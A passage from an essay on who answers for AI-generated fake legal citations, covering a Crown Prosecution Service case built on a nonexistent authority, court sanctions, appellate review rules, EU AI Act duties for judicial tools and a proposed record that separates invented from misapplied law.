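A prosecutor can do harm with an invented authority before any court sees it. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed a case against a boy, now 14, over a sexual offence he allegedly committed at 11, and decided to continue it. Her written record relied three times on *R v J*, a nonexistent decision with a 2024 Court of Appeal citation. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later.

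The boy's lawyers discovered that the prosecutor had relied on a nonexistent case, *R v J*, only after the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). A week later the prosecutor said in a witness statement that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had drawn from *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either, and were also wrong in law and contrary to CPS guidance.

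The High Court decided the case, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, on 29 October. It called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. Rose (2026) quotes the reasoning in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. The boy's barrister had accepted that the real question was whether any of the principles was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance, and that several were uncontroversial. The judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others. The judges allowed the challenge to proceed on two other grounds and then dismissed it.

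This does not conflict with the principle of legality. The boy still faced a charge under real law, which did not depend on *R v J*, and the judges could test the principles without the case that supposedly established them. If the prosecutor had invented the offence itself, the same test would have ended the prosecution, because no correct principle would have remained.

The judgment does not mention AI. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian, which understands that the false case came from an AI response during an internet search. The CPS told the newspaper that the error arose from legal research on the internet, and that its policy rules out using AI to make legal decisions and requires human checks for accuracy.

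In the second such incident in a year, the CPS cited two nonexistent authorities while opposing two extradition appeals, to show that courts still followed a 2008 House of Lords decision. The Law Gazette reports that junior counsel then copied both citations into another document. A reader of that document would have seen a barrister's work and could not have told from it that nobody had looked up the cases. The CPS admitted the mistake before the hearing, and the judge accepted its apology.

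English courts have threatened more than this. In June 2025 Dame Victoria Sharp, then a senior High Court judge, warned that lawyers who misuse AI could face anything from public admonishment to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. But Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* found no sign in the extradition ruling that the judge had applied the court's 2025 guidance on further action. Rose likewise notes that the court in the boy's case indicated no action over the false citation.

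The American government lawyer fared much worse. Besides the reprimand, he lost his job, and Judge Numbers would have considered a heavier sanction had the lawyer kept it. Candour explains part of the difference, but not all of it, since the English court was also unhappy with the explanation it received. The American lawyer first called the errors "clerical" and admitted using AI only when questioned in court, while a public defender in the same district who reported her own invented cases was simply allowed to correct her document.

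Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* (2026) reported that Numbers had also asked why the whole US Attorney's office should not share responsibility. He sanctioned only the individual lawyer. By then, the head of the office had ordered every lawyer to take two ethics courses and to personally check each "quote or proposition". That instruction covers both errors, because checking a proposition means reading the source.

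### Judges and the duty to decide

A judge's duty goes further than a lawyer's because the judge must personally make the decision as well as sign it. The Quebec court that annulled the Montreal award applied this duty to an arbitrator. The 2025 version of the English judiciary's AI guidance makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name and advises them not to use AI for legal research. The July 2025 interim guidance for US federal courts advises users to verify AI output and cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI.

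Linna and Linna (2025) state in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that every step of a judicial decision must be justifiable and controllable, so that the parties, higher courts and the public can examine it. An invented provision removes this control completely, whereas a misapplied one still leaves readers a real text to compare with the facts.

Linna and Linna also point out that a judge, unlike a scholar, may not leave a question open. A research tool that answers "cannot tell" therefore leaves the question to the judge, who should have been responsible for it from the start.

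When a judge has relied on invented law, an appeal court ordinarily asks whether the error mattered. Under one version of this approach, which American lawyers call the tipsy coachman rule, the court lets a correct result stand even though the reasons for it were wrong. The name comes from an Oliver Goldsmith poem in which a drunk coachman still gets the carriage home.

Mixon (2026), the managing attorney of a California appeal court, argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* for an exception under which decisions that rest on fabricated authority would be reversed automatically, with no inquiry into whether the fabrication did any harm. He reasons that a higher court cannot properly review a decision's reasoning when it cannot trust the authority behind it.

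The argument is strongest where the trial judge had discretion. Suppose a judge refuses a parent's request to move abroad with a child, applying a test from an invented case. The appeal court can find the correct test, but it did not hear the witnesses and would have to guess how the judge would have weighed their evidence under that test. A fixed rule avoids this guess and gives trial judges a good reason to check the draft orders that winning lawyers hand them. It also means the losing party does not have to prove how the invented case influenced the judge's thinking.

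Defenders of the ordinary approach can answer that appeal courts can often do without a real citation. They decide pure questions of law afresh, so they can test a legal proposition even if its citation is invented, as the English judges did in the boy's case. Reversal also harms the winner, who may have had nothing to do with the false citation and must now pay for a second hearing that ends the same way. An automatic rule might even encourage a lawyer who spotted an invented case in the opponent's brief to say nothing, then use it to overturn the judgment if the client lost. In California, the state constitution is a further obstacle, because it allows courts to set aside judgments for most procedural errors only if there was a miscarriage of justice.

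I don't think reversal should be automatic whenever a fake citation appears. Mixon's wording is also limited to decisions that rely on one.

The meaning of "rest on" is harder to settle. If the judge needed the invented case only to support a settled rule, an appeal court can simply replace it with a real citation. If the case supplied the test for a discretionary decision, a new hearing is safer. If an invented provision was the only basis for a conviction, the conviction must be quashed, however guilty the defendant looks, unless the law allows the court to substitute a real offence.

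Mixon's rule also could not extend to misapplied law. Judges misread real provisions every day, and if each misreading led to reversal regardless of harm, few judgments would survive an appeal. An automatic rule would therefore have to distinguish sharply between invented and misapplied law, and lawyers would dispute how to classify invented quotations from real statutes.

### Courts and developers under the EU AI Act

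The rules so far apply to people who sign documents. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the public bodies that use them. Point 8 of Annex III classifies a system as "high-risk", the Act's strictest category short of a ban, if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to concrete facts. The category also covers systems used in a similar way in arbitration and other out-of-court procedures.

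A statute-research tool built for judges is therefore likely to be high-risk, while the same tool sold to a law firm for its own use is not covered by this point. A system can also fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not significantly influence decisions. A program that only checks whether Article 1300 exists might qualify for this exception, if it counts as AI at all.

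For high-risk systems, four duties matter most here:

- **Accuracy:** the system must be appropriately accurate, and the developer must state its accuracy levels and how it measured them (Article 15).
- **Records:** the system must be able to log events automatically (Article 12).
- **Oversight:** people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to over-trust it, and disregard its output (Article 14).
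- **Use:** the court or other body using the system must assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26).

None of these articles distinguishes invented from misapplied law. A developer could report one accuracy figure for both, and a court buying the tool would not know which error its staff still had to check for. Buyers could cite the duty to state how accuracy was measured when asking for a separate rate for each.

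These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendments that followed moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European court that uses such a tool must rely mainly on its own procedural law and guidance.

Annex III also covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, which could include an AI version of Australia's Robodebt scheme. The logs might record how the system averaged each person's income, but someone would still have to check whether any statute permitted the averaging.

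### Promises that software does not hallucinate

Developers can also answer for what they advertise. The closest official action concerns medicine. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000, and the Attorney General alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures.

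The US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had marketed its service as a "robot lawyer". The Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer. An order that became final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and bars it from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a human lawyer.

Neither case was about an invented statute. LexisNexis's slogan of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" would be harder to attack than either company's claim, because LexisNexis could argue that it promised only that each link led to a real document. It could support that promise by checking that each document exists. The tests by Magesh and colleagues showed that a buyer who thought the slogan meant that the documents supported the answers would have been badly misled, but a regulator would need to establish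 that ordinary buyers read it that way.

### A record that separates the two errors

Disputes over responsibility often depend on what happened before someone signed. In the boy's case, the written record showed the false citation but not where it came from, so the prosecutor had to explain it in a witness statement six months later. The American government lawyer first blamed an unfinished draft. A record made at the time would have shown where the boy's false citation came from and whether an unfinished draft was to blame in the American case.

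Suppose the town requires one for every provision that its prosecutor's system cites. The table shows what it might contain for the two wrong answers about Anna if the prosecutor asked on 12 May.

| Entry | Invented provision | Misapplied provision |
|---|---|---|
| Register version | Town code as in force on 10 May | Town code as in force on 10 May |
| Texts retrieved | Articles 1 to 3 | Articles 1 to 3 |
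| Model's output | Article 4 punishes unauthorised use | Article 1, quoted word for word, makes the ride theft |
| Existence check | Not found | Found, wording matches |
| Applicability check | Not reached | Intention to keep: nothing in the file |
| Approval | Name, date, texts read, changes made | Name, date, texts read, changes made |

The register version matters because a reviewer who checked only the current code in September would find the town's real Article 4, in force since July, and might conclude that the system had been right.

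The retrieved texts help locate the fault. If a cited provision is in neither the register nor the retrieved texts, the model invented it. If it is in the retrieved texts but not in the register, the collection contains something false or outdated, as Westlaw and Lexis briefly did with the fake case from New York. If the provision is real but the search did not return it, the model probably cited it from memory. If the search returned the right provision and the model cited another, the developer should examine the model before rebuilding the search engine.

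The record should keep the model's output separate from the text the lawyer signed, because later edits can hide an invented quotation, as deleting the quotation marks did in the Delaware fee dispute.

According to UNC Law Library, Lexis plans a feature that will label each suspected hallucination in a decision as an invented citation, an invented case name attached to a real citation, an invented quotation or an invented holding. A lookup can catch the first three, but somebody has to read the case to catch the fourth. Lexis will have to infer the label from the published decision, whereas a record of the checks would already contain it.

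Six months is too short to keep such a record. The prosecutor wrote her decision on 21 April 2026, and the High Court heard the boy's challenge on 20 October. If the AI Act's six-month minimum had applied and the CPS had kept its logs no longer than that, the logs from 21 April would have expired the day after the hearing, and those for any earlier research would already have been gone. Criminal cases need a record that lasts at least until the last appeal.

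Lawyers can fairly object that a complete log of their research would show an opponent how they prepared the case, which many legal systems keep confidential. A court could let the lawyer keep the log and ask for the entry on a particular citation only when someone shows that the citation is false.

The approval entry is the easiest to reduce to a formality. Two prosecutors approved the decision that relied on *R v J*, but the second signature added nothing because neither seems to have looked for the case. An approval is more useful if it names the text the approver opened, which nobody could have truthfully done for *R v J*.
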